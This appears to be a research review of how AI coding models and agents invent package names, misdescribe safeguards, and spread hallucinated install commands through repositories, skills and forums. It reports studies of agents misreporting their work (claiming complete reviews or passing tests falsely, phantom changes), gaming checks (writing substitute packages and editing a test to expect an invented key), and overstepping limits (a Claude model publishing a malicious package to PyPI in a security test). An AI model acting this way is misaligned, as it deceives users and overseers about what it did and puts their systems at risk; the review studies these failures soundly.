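Models can also import nonexistent parts of real packages. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 Python files that models had written for toolkits such as LangChain. It found 28 imports of libraries, modules or classes that do not exist, including an "OpenAIGym" supposedly from OpenAI's real package. Another 93 imports gave the wrong location for a real component. A registry lookup would miss many of these errors because the package exists. The researchers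 chose these toolkits because they change often, so the counts are probably higher than for ordinary code.

Models also invent other things that a program can fetch. Li and Gao found invented web domains and GitHub accounts, and most of the plugins their four models suggested for GitHub Actions did not exist. GitHub Actions is a service that automatically builds and tests a project's code, and many projects run their security checks through such plugins. This finding is therefore more relevant to safeguards than most counts of invented packages, although a missing plugin stops the run with an error. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the full GitHub addresses of popular projects. For recent projects, the models got the owner's name wrong in 92% of cases.

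The rate is also far higher when the invented name comes from the user. In the test by Dasu and colleagues, the models complied with 94% of the requests for nonexistent npm packages and 63% of those for nonexistent PyPI packages. Someone who copies an invented package name from a tutorial and asks a model how to use it is making the same kind of request.

### Newer models and agents

Newer models have since surpassed the five that Churilov tested. Those five answered without searching the web or running anything, whereas an agent can try to install a package and see whether the command fails. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the measured rates may be too low if the questions were in the models' training data.

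Recent tests of agents have measured related errors, but not how often agents invent names. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks to two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Opus agent chose an outdated version of a package or plugin in 29% of the relevant runs, and the DeepSeek agent did so in 39%.

The errors depended heavily on whether the agent consulted a registry. For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used installation commands that look up the latest release, and they chose no outdated versions. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote the version from memory and were out of date in all 30 of their runs. The tasks were unlikely to prompt invented names because they called for very popular packages, but installation commands that consult a registry should also expose a name that does not exist.

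That protection depends on the agent using the command. When Sharma and colleagues told the Claude agent to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, it tried to. Reliance on memory also led to the opposite mistake. When shown the version number of a real new release, DeepSeek sometimes concluded that the release did not exist and that someone was trying to trick it.

Park directly compared coding agents on invented names, using models from spring 2025. Eleven models first wrote code for 100 tasks, and Park then ran the ten tasks with the most inventions through several agents by hand. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the models had, and one with live search and documentation tools invented fewer still, but every agent invented some. The improvement is probably overstated, because tasks chosen for unusually bad results tend to look better on a second attempt. The counts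 may also include real import names mistaken for inventions. Park's example of an invented module, "opentelemetry", is the correct import name for the real package opentelemetry-api.

Agents may also have fewer occasions to invent a package than a chatbot that writes programs from scratch. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes proposed by agents and found that only 1.3% added a new package to the project. These figures don't show what the agents tried to install before submitting the changes.

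Even when an agent discovers that a package is unavailable, the user may not find out. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on small projects that needed a package the agent could not obtain. An agent running Qwen3.5 Plus wrote its own substitute in all 16 runs without a rule against doing so, and in 15 of 24 runs with such a rule. The projects' tests then passed. Neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a substitute in any of 16 runs in a simpler system that gave the agent a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem.

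In one of its tests, Matter added a real safeguard to an existing project, a check that verified the signature on incoming messages, but left out the secret key the check needed. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then made one up. It wrote a package to supply the invented key and changed the test to expect the matching signature.

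## When an agent's description of its own code claims more than the code does

A coding agent documents its work in code comments, the README, a short message with each saved change (a commit), a pull request describing the whole set of changes, and a final summary for the user. It is better placed than a model describing someone else's product from memory, because it can open the files and run them. But it also works from the user's request, its own plan and its notes on earlier steps, and a sentence about a safeguard can come from any of these instead of from the finished code.

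### How a claim outlives the code behind it

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to build a small web service with rate limiting, which slows down password guessing by capping how many requests one client can send in a given time.

1. The agent writes the README from its plan, including the line "Each client may send at most 100 requests a minute."
2. It adds a rate limiter and runs the tests. The tests send several hundred requests in a few seconds, so the limiter blocks them and they fail.
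3. The agent takes the limiter out so that it can work on the other failures, and notes that it should put it back.
4. After an hour of other repairs, the tests pass. The agent never returns to the note.
5. It writes the pull request description from the README and the original task list: "Adds rate limiting. All tests pass."

The tests pass, and the claim about rate limiting was true at step 2. The service runs without errors when the limiter is missing, so a reader would have to send 101 requests in a minute to notice.

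Yang and colleagues compared agents' reports with the logs of their work and describe real cases in which the code existed but had no effect. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding rated high or critical. The search page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. Another agent wrote a filter to keep certain sessions out of a list, and its tests passed. But under one condition the program skipped the step that set what to exclude, so the filter excluded nothing.

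### Pull requests that describe missing changes

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for such gaps in 23,247 pull requests that five agents had submitted to public projects. They gave each one a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the pull request changed the kinds of file its description mentions, such as tests. The task-type part checks whether the wording suits the labelled task, such as a bug fix. The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as seriously inconsistent, because that threshold agreed best with the labels two of them had given to 600 pull requests by hand.

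If a description claims new tests but no test file changed, the file-type part is 0. Even with full marks on the other two parts, the total is then 0.6, just under the threshold. The rate-limiting pull request would probably score close to 1, because it changes both code and README, has a description of normal length and reads like a new feature. The formula doesn't test what the code does, so it catches missing files much better than missing protections.

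The score marked 406 pull requests (1.7%) as seriously inconsistent, with large differences between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Seriously inconsistent | Accepted, if inconsistent | Accepted, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
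| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

The 1.7% figure is rough. On the hand-labelled sample, the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, so about a quarter of its alarms were false and it missed 45% of the real mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true number would be about 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550, or 2.4%. This estimate is also uncertain, because the researchers spread the sample across high and low scores instead of drawing it purely at random. They also treated partly accurate descriptions as accurate for this count.

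Gong and colleagues classified 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by hand. The most common problem, found in 45.4% of these (about 196), was the phantom change, which the description claims but the code does not contain. Another 22.0% left out important changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or unfinished text. Phantom changes made up a larger share of the mismatches in pull requests for tests (55%) and bug fixes (53.5%). A test that exists only in the description is a nonexistent safeguard. But the researchers did not count security claims separately, so readers cannot tell how many of the roughly 196 phantom changes described a protection.

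Some phantom changes are easier to spot than the rate-limiting example. The researchers advise reviewers to check that a pull request is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". In those cases the agent described work it had planned, then did little or none of it. This may partly explain Copilot's high rate, since 74% of its mismatches were phantom changes.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the seriously inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, which had only eight of its 234 inconsistent pull requests accepted. Without Copilot, the figures are about 62% and 82%. The association remained when the researchers controlled for agent, task type and change size, but it doesn't prove that the descriptions caused the rejections. The 115 inconsistent pull requests that projects accepted matter more than the rejected ones, because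 their false descriptions are now part of the projects' histories.

### Why the average description still looks accurate

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) reached a more favourable result in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, using data from the same collection. They compared 24,014 pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people and measured how closely each description resembled its code. Two measures rely on shared words. The other two use models that convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Agents scored slightly higher than people on all four. On the two model-based measures, where 1 is a perfect match, agents averaged 0.94 and 0.83, compared with 0.93 and 0.78 for people.

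This is compatible with what Gong and colleagues found. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests that contained code changes, which excludes empty and rejected ones. Projects had rejected 291 of the 406 pull requests that Gong's team flagged. An average over thousands of descriptions can also stay high when one or two in a hundred are badly wrong.

More importantly, a description can closely resemble code and still be false, as when "Adds rate limiting" describes code that loads a rate limiter but never uses it. Gong and colleagues tried a model-based similarity measure as an alternative to their own score, and it flagged 60% of pull requests. In the hand-labelled sample, only about 8% of its flags were correct.

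Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, scored commit messages and pull request descriptions separately. Agents scored higher than people on commit messages, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68, and slightly lower on pull request descriptions, at 0.86 against 0.88. The pull request score compares the description with the commit messages, not with the code, so repeating a false commit message would raise the score. Pham and Ghaleb warn that such scores may miss factual errors.

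Their result does suggest where errors might enter. In the rate-limiting illustration, the commit messages "Add rate limiter" and "Fix failing tests" would both be fair when the agent wrote them, but the summary is false because the second change undid the first.

### Checks that agents report but did not carry out

Tests and reviews are safeguards, so an agent that falsely claims to have tested or reviewed something is describing a safeguard that doesn't exist. Such false reports are the best evidence about nonexistent safeguards in the narrow sense.

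In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve recent models five jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. Each job involved reviewing a whole folder of files, few enough for every model to hold them all at once. The researchers asked each agent what its review had covered, then compared the answer with the log of what it had read. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file.

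In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs (52.8%), failed to mention the gap in another 213 (27.5%), and admitted it in the remaining 152. The two misleading outcomes together ranged from 59% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but it left the gap unmentioned in 66%.

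The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most, 77%, but they had warned the user.

Dividing the work among several agents made reviews more complete but did not fix the failure to disclose gaps. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents (additional agents that report back to the first) or forbade them to do so. When a delegated review was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

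These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues built large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the figures to all agent tasks. They also used a Claude model to judge what each report claimed.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tested four coding agents, gives a more reassuring picture of ordinary programming. Logs from two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, showed that the agent had run the project's tests before its final message in all 288 steps. Across the four agents, the paper reports 13 confirmed cases of an agent claiming more than it had achieved. Effort may explain the contrast with the file reviews, since an agent can run a whole test suite with one command but has to open many files to review a folder. If so, an agent's claim that the tests pass deserves more trust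 than its claim that it reviewed every file.

An agent can run a real test and still claim more than the test showed. Yang and colleagues analysed 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had conceded after a user challenged them. In 21 of these, the agent had misreported what a check found, and in 56 it had treated a limited result as proof of something larger. One agent ran a 19-millisecond test of a rebuilt plugin, using a simulated program in place of the real one, and said the plugin should start normally. The plugin froze the next time the user tried it.

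Agents also report a result from one version of the software as if it applied to another. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that submitted a fix and announced that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The system was healthy, but it was still running the old version without the fix. In a similar case in *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both trial cases, but the model had never run the finished version.

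Inaccurate reports by agents are common among the problems that developers notice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had reported its work inaccurately, for example by falsely claiming that tests or deployments had succeeded. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. Yang and colleagues took their 339 claims from Tang and colleagues' data, so the two studies are not independent. Both also depend on developers noticing a problem, and developers are unlikely to object to a missing safeguard that causes no visible trouble.

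Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. If graders see only a final report, an agent that admits to reading half the files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

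### Skills and tools that do something else

Agent skills also come with descriptions of what their code does, which users and agents often rely on without reading the code. For *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 4,556 skills from four public sources, including official collections from Anthropic and OpenAI. They first read 920 of the descriptions to draw up 11 categories of security-relevant behaviour, such as reading files, using passwords and contacting other computers.

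Their tool, SkillScope, then searched each skill's code for these operations and mapped how data could pass between them, for example from a stored password to an outside server. It gave this map and the full description to GPT-5, which judged whether the code went beyond what the description covered. Two of the researchers also reviewed every skill without seeing the tool's verdicts or each other's.

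The reviewers confirmed a mismatch in 428 skills (9.4%). SkillScope had found 413 of these and raised 74 false alarms. In another 1,106 skills (24.3%), the description was just less detailed than the code. For instance, a description might mention a summary report without naming the file where the skill saves it.

Of the 413 mismatches, 212 involved a skill that read a password, key or similar credential and sent it to an outside service. In 91, text from the user or local files could end up in a command that the computer ran. Another 54 involved running other programs, changing permissions or installing software. The remaining 56 included undisclosed data storage and new destinations for data.

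The missing safeguard here is a limit that the reader infers. If a description mentions only "analyze code style", a user may reasonably assume that the skill won't send their keys to another machine, and run it in a folder that contains some. Nobody promised this, so the description is incomplete rather than false. Some of the 212 cases are fairly ordinary, such as skills whose descriptions name the outside service but don't mention sending it a key, which many services require from every user. He and colleagues did not investigate whether people or models wrote the descriptions, or whether anyone meant to mislead.

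Plainly overstated descriptions are more common among tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call outside software. An agent chooses an MCP tool from its name, inputs and a short description, and normally cannot see the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions and code of 17,030 tools and found mismatches in 1,907, or 11.2%. Their headline figure is 9.93% because it includes another 2,170 tools in the total that had no description. The mismatches affected 35% of the servers that supply the tools, but 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches.

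In the most common type of mismatch, 35.4% of the total, the description claimed a function that the code did not provide. In about a quarter of mismatches, the tool did something the description didn't mention, such as changing permissions or sending data elsewhere. Other tools did a different job from the one described, such as a tool described as a local weather forecast whose code looked up exchange rates.

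Shi and colleagues used a Claude model to make the comparisons, and its answers depended heavily on how they worded the question. In a hand-checked sample of 400 tools, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when they asked whether the description and code were consistent. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it found every mismatch, but 21% of the mismatches it reported were false. They then asked both questions and had the model resolve any disagreement between its answers, which raised accuracy to 97%.

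The sample also suggests that 11.2% is an underestimate, because five of the 200 tools the method judged consistent were actually mismatches. At that rate, it would have missed nearly 400 mismatches in the full set, and the true share would be about 13%. As with the skills, these figures cover descriptions written by people as well as by models, and functions of every kind.

### Privacy policies

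A privacy policy describes an app's safeguards to people who will never see its code. These safeguards include limits on what data the app collects and who receives it. A model can write a policy in seconds from little more than the app's name, and will probably include the usual assurances. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity* (Ahi, 2025) lists fake or inconsistent policies among the risks of building apps with AI. But no study seems to measure how often AI-written policies misdescribe what their apps do.

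Any such study would need human-written policies for comparison, because mismatches between policy and practice were common before language models. *Privacy Washing* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which up to 42.4% of apps behaved inconsistently with their policies. It also cites a literature review in which only 10.9% of papers on automated privacy policy analysis dealt with such mismatches.

Mass-producing privacy policies that nobody has fitted to the product doesn't require a language model either. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined the policies of Actions, add-ons that connect customised versions of ChatGPT to outside services. Where the policies were nearly identical, the text came from a free online generator, and mostly only the Action's name differed. A reader may recognise a template they have seen before, but a model can write a different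 policy for every app, which would make it harder to notice that the policy was written without knowledge of the app.

Models can also add a safeguard when they explain someone else's policy. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) tested an assistant that answers questions about privacy policies. One answer included the claim that PayPal "undergoes external audits and reviews" to make sure it follows its own rules on anonymising data. The policy did not mention any such audits, though PayPal may well undergo them.

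## How invented instructions spread through repositories, tutorials and forums

People and programs mostly copy technical instructions without running them, so a false line can spread widely before anyone notices. The spread of two invented commands for installing packages can be traced by searching for an exact string that each contains. Neither package would have been a safeguard, but a false sentence about a protection can spread by the same routes.

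### "pip install huggingface-cli"

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a command-line tool called `huggingface-cli`. The tool came in a package called `huggingface_hub`, so the correct installation command, given in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, is `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Models often gave `pip install huggingface-cli` instead, but PyPI had no package of that name until December 2023.

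Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Lasso, came across the command while putting 47,803 "how to" questions to four models, with a prompt that told them to admit when they didn't know. Lanyado, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that invented packages turned up in 22.2% of GPT-3.5's answers, 24.2% of GPT-4's, 29.1% of Cohere's and 64.5% of Gemini's. (The 24.2% sometimes quoted for GPT-3.5 is really GPT-4's rate.)

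Lanyado then registered huggingface-cli as an empty package. Its PyPI page, *HuggingFace integration*, lists a 745-byte file and no description. Security scanners download every new package, so Lanyado also uploaded one called "blabladsa123", which nobody would install on purpose, to see how many downloads came from scanners. In three months, huggingface-cli had more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic.

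A search of GitHub found that several large companies used or recommended the package. One example was the README of an Alibaba research project. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) identified the project as GraphTranslator and dated the faulty instruction to February 2024, about two months after Lanyado registered the name. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a DeepLearning.AI news summary, adds that a Hugging Face project called the package until Lanyado told the company, and that GraphTranslator has since removed the reference.

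The documented spread ends there, though older tutorials may well still include the command. Even the correct instruction is now dated, because Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* replaced the huggingface-cli command with hf in October 2025.

The downloads show that many computers requested a package by this name, but not how many people did or where anyone found the command. One automated build system can fetch the same package hundreds of times. The DeepLearning.AI summary gives a lower figure, more than 15,000, and says it is unclear whether the cause was generated code, bad advice on forums or user error.

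Nobody has shown that a model wrote the line in Alibaba's README either. Someone who types "huggingface-cli" every day could easily assume that the package has the same name, and people make this mistake without a model's help. *npx Confusion*, by Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes very similar mistakes. Eriksen registered 128 npm names that appeared in published commands but belonged to no package. They were downloaded 121,539 times between July 2025 and January 2026. Three names accounted for 79% of these downloads, and in each case people had used the name of a tool's command instead of the name of its package. For example, "cucumber-js" is a command from the package @cucumber/cucumber.

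Lanyado's experiment may also have helped the false instruction survive. Before December 2023, anyone who tested it would have got an error, but afterwards it installed an empty package. The real tool comes with huggingface_hub, so anyone who already had that library could run the wrong command, find that huggingface-cli worked, and conclude that the instruction was right.

### "npx react-codeshift"

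The origin of react-codeshift is much clearer. A model apparently blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, which automatically rewrite old code for newer versions of a library. On October 17, 2025, someone added 47 AI-written agent skills to the GitHub repository wshobson/agents in a single commit. At least two of them included instructions for agents to run "npx react-codeshift". The npx command runs a tool from npm, downloading it first if it isn't already on the computer.

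In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the command to that commit and found no sign that a person had reviewed it. By January 14, 2026, when Eriksen registered the package name with a harmless placeholder, 237 repositories contained the command. About 100 were forks, complete copies of the original repository under other accounts, with the file in its original place. One user had copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories. A handful of others had moved it to a different folder, one had translated it into Japanese, and one had replaced npx with bunx, which fetches the same package. These figures leave roughly 100 repositories unaccounted for, although Eriksen calls the pattern "almost entirely direct forks".

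The placeholder had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal traffic from scanners and mirrors (servers that keep copies of the registry). Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Eriksen attributes these 12 downloads to agents following the skills, since an unused package normally gets none after the first day. That is plausible, but they could also have come from curious developers or late scanners. The number is also tiny compared with the 3,994 downloads that openapi-generator-cli, one of the names in Eriksen's larger collection, had in a single week. Although the command had spread to hundreds of repositories, hardly anyone seems to have been running it.

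The original repository, wshobson/agents, was popular. *React Modernization*, a page in the skills.sh directory of agent skills, lists it with 36,800 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and 8,800 installations of this one skill. Many of those installations may be of a corrected version, because the directory first recorded the skill on January 20. Eriksen wrote that no major repository was involved, which may be true of the copies.

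The invented command was corrected fairly quickly. In a security audit on February 16, Snyk found that a republished version of the skill called the real jscodeshift. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), an audit dated March 7, describes the same fix in the original skill. Both audits still gave the skill a warning because the new commands download scripts from the internet and run them. The invented command is also gone from the main file of another later version, Tessl's *React Modernization*.

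Not all the copies were corrected. In July 2026, the version that HermeticOrmus republished in *React Modernization* still included instructions to install jscodeshift, which exists, and then run react-codeshift. The skills.sh directory also lists this uncorrected copy. The false command was therefore still in circulation at least four months after it was corrected at the source.

### Why copying preserves the error

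A fork copies a project as it is at that moment. If the original project later fixes a mistake, the mistake stays in the fork until the fork's owner brings in the change, and many people fork a project once and never return to it. Mistakes persist in the same way in copies of templates, which are starter projects that people adapt. The copy may not even record where it came from, and the person adapting it changes only the parts that matter to their own project.

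Documentation plugins, such as those in the wshobson/agents collection, give an agent extra instructions and can also spread invented ones. Installing a plugin copies its text to the user's computer, and directories republish it on their own pages. A maintainer who corrects the original can't correct those copies and probably doesn't know that most of them exist.

Instruction files written by a model for an agent get the least human attention. As Eriksen points out, a skill looks like documentation, so people don't review it as they would code, although an agent may carry out every command in it. Someone who gets an error while following a README has a reason to report it, but a user whose agent runs the command may not see it fail.

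Tutorials differ because their writers usually intend people to follow them by hand. But those writers often work from other tutorials and test the steps on a computer where the software is already set up. This can completely hide a mistake in an npx command, because npx looks for the tool on the computer before it checks the registry. For example, "npx cucumber-js" works for a writer who has installed the real cucumber package, but a newcomer who hasn't installed it will download whatever somebody has registered as "cucumber-js". Neither of the two traced cases leads clearly into a tutorial, so this part of the explanation is based on how the tools work.

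An invented security setting would pass the same kind of test. A tutorial author could try the password file described earlier, see it reject a short password, and publish it with the meaningless "check_userpass" line still in place.

### Forum answers and Stack Overflow's ban

Readers have an extra reason to trust a forum answer pasted from a model, because other users seem to have approved it. On Stack Overflow, readers vote on answers and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Someone who finds the page two years later sees the votes but can't tell whether the voters ran the code.

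Stack Overflow's moderators banned the use of ChatGPT in writing posts on December 5, 2022, five days after OpenAI released it. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2022), they called the ban temporary because it came only from the moderators who happened to be on the site that weekend. Their main reason, as quoted by techyes (2022), was that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but "typically look like they might be good". The answers were also so easy to produce that people were flooding the site with them.

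The ban is still in place and now covers text written with the help of any generative AI tool, everywhere on the site except users' own profiles. Under Stack Overflow's *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, moderators will probably delete such a post, along with any reputation points its author earned from it, and may suspend repeat offenders. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform rules, notes that the site also justifies the ban on the grounds that people who ask there may already have looked for answers elsewhere. Those who have already tried a chatbot gain little from another chatbot's answer.

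Enforcing a ban on AI-generated answers depends on users, who report suspected AI text to moderators as plagiarism. *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) describes a detector trained on human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, and moderators removed some answers after it flagged them. But such a ban applies to AI answers even when they are correct, and false answers stay up if nobody suspects that AI wrote them.

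Stack Overflow is part of Stack Exchange, a network whose other sites set their own rules. *UQ* (2025) found no network-wide ban on generative AI. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) therefore compared sites with and without bans. A detector flagged 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as AI-written. After a ban, the flagged share was significantly lower than on sites without one, but it didn't fall to zero.

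Far fewer people now ask questions on Stack Overflow. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) reports 1,304 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014, and attributes the decline to both AI tools and years of harsh moderation that drove newcomers away. The decline probably reduces the number of new false answers, but it also leaves fewer people to correct old ones. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, which found that the most respected users were leaving at an accelerating rate.

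The company disputes claims that Stack Overflow is dead. In an October 2026 reply reported in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's senior vice president of community argued that knowledge hasn't disappeared just because people reach it differently. That is partly right, since the old answers are still online, but when someone asks a chatbot privately, there is no public page where a stranger could point out the chatbot's mistake.

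Stack Exchange has also tried AI answers of its own. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes an experiment, on sites whose moderators agree to take part, that hides each AI draft until members have checked and edited it. Unlike the ban, this checks the content before publication. Whether it catches an invented setting depends on whether members try the setting or only read about it.

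### How much of the web AI writes

Estimates of the amount of AI-written text vary widely, even between studies that use the same material. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text. Among English-only pages, the share was 32.8%.

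*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors, Open Pangram, and found significant signs of AI writing in only 10% of English pages from July 2026.

Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjust for the detectors' mistakes. Visokay's team uses texts of known origin to estimate how much AI writing the detectors miss, and pages from before 2022 to estimate how often they wrongly flag human writing. It also leaves out very short pages and weights its sample to match the whole archive. The two teams may also have separated human from AI-edited text differently. The threefold gap between their estimates is still a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

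Newer pages contain much more AI text. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. The company Graphite classified about half of new articles as AI-written, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), but Graphite used a different detector and counted only articles.

Detectors also perform unevenly. Visokay and colleagues used a second detector, Binoculars, only on English because it caught only about 15% of the AI text in a test of other languages. Bestvater and colleagues warn that their detector sometimes mistakes human writing for AI text and AI text for human writing. It may be accurate enough to track a trend across half a million pages, but it can't establish whether AI wrote a particular manual.

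The results by type of site give a rough idea of where AI-written documentation is likely to be. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .gov and .edu. It was 27.5% on sites with the fewest important links from other sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the best-connected ones. A small software company's manual is more likely to be in the first group, where fewer knowledgeable readers will see a mistake. But neither study sorted pages by subject, so there is no figure for technical documentation.

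Studies of code repositories are closer to the subject but harder to trust. *Code2Doc* (2025) flagged 2.9% of the code descriptions in a dataset as possibly AI-written, using simple signs such as stock phrases and the presence of nearly every standard heading. This method would flag documentation written by a careful person and miss text from a model told to write briefly. The dataset was also curated for quality, so it doesn't represent ordinary repositories.

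*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran several AI detectors on projects from 2021 to 2025. The share of comments flagged as AI-written stayed level, while the share of code flagged fell. Programmers' use of AI grew greatly over those years, so the most likely explanation is that the detectors were worse at recognising output from newer models. The study treats the detectors' results only as a proxy.

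A more reliable method is to look for traces that agents leave behind, such as a configuration file or a signature in a commit message. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for these traces. Searching only for official bot accounts would have undercounted the use of Claude Code by a factor of 30. Many projects contained an agent's configuration file and no other trace. This method can show that an agent worked on a project, but not which sentences of the README it wrote.

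### Errors in vendors' own documentation

Official documentation matters most because readers use it to settle disagreements between other sources. Some of it contains invented commands. In July 2025 Eriksen ran "npx mikro-orm-esm", a command from the manual of the database tool MikroORM, and got an error because no such package existed. The command later appeared in 80 GitHub search results, and Eriksen's placeholder package under that name had 314 downloads.

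Nobody has shown that a model wrote that line or made the mistakes in Alibaba's README and Hugging Face's project. Provide Foundry's notice, by contrast, warns of invented features but doesn't identify any. The clearest case of a vendor's AI inventing a security rule is still Cursor's one-device limit, which appeared in a support email, not a manual.

### What nobody has counted

None of these studies separates false security guidance from other AI-written text. Multiplying the 24% of pages with AI text by an error rate from a test of chatbots, for example, would give a misleading estimate of how common such guidance is, because much of the text counted as AI-written is human work that a model has edited, and some authors check what they publish.

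The abstract of a study of websites between 2022 and 2025, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026), reports no statistically significant sign that more AI text has made the web less accurate. But the study covers the web as a whole, and security manuals are such a small part of it that they could have become much less accurate without affecting the result.

Counting false descriptions of safeguards directly would be much harder than searching for an invented package name. A sentence such as "the server blocks an address after five failed logins" is true of many products and false of others, and its wording changes from page to page. Researchers would have to work out which product and version each page describes, install it, and test whether it blocks the address.

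## What happens when agents follow documentation that points to nothing

A person who runs an installation command for a missing package gets an error, then usually searches for the product, finds the right package and carries on after losing a few minutes. An agent may do the same, or it may work around the missing package, as one agent in Matter's tests did by writing its own substitute. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a security test in which a Claude model found a document naming a missing Python package. The model published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, and 15 outside systems downloaded it.

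Once somebody registers the missing name, the command installs whatever that person uploaded. The downloads of Lanyado's empty package suggest that people aren't especially careful about this either, but they have a few chances, which an agent may not have, to notice a problem. They may open the package's page in the registry and find no description, or wonder why a large company's tool is only two days old. In an ordinary terminal, npx asks for confirmation before downloading a package. When it detects no interactive terminal, as is often the case when an agent runs it, it skips the prompt and downloads the package.

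### The llms.txt experiment

In August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli security startup, reported what happened when they registered some of the unclaimed names that appeared in companies' own documentation. They had scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. From each site they collected the llms.txt file and, if there was one, llms-full.txt, a longer version that usually contains the documentation itself.

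The researchers found 8,265 files, 120 of which named at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered, according to a news report quoted in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026). Each of the 120 files was on a different site, and they represented about 1.5% of the files and 1.9% of the sites. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) reports that these files contained 227 installation commands.

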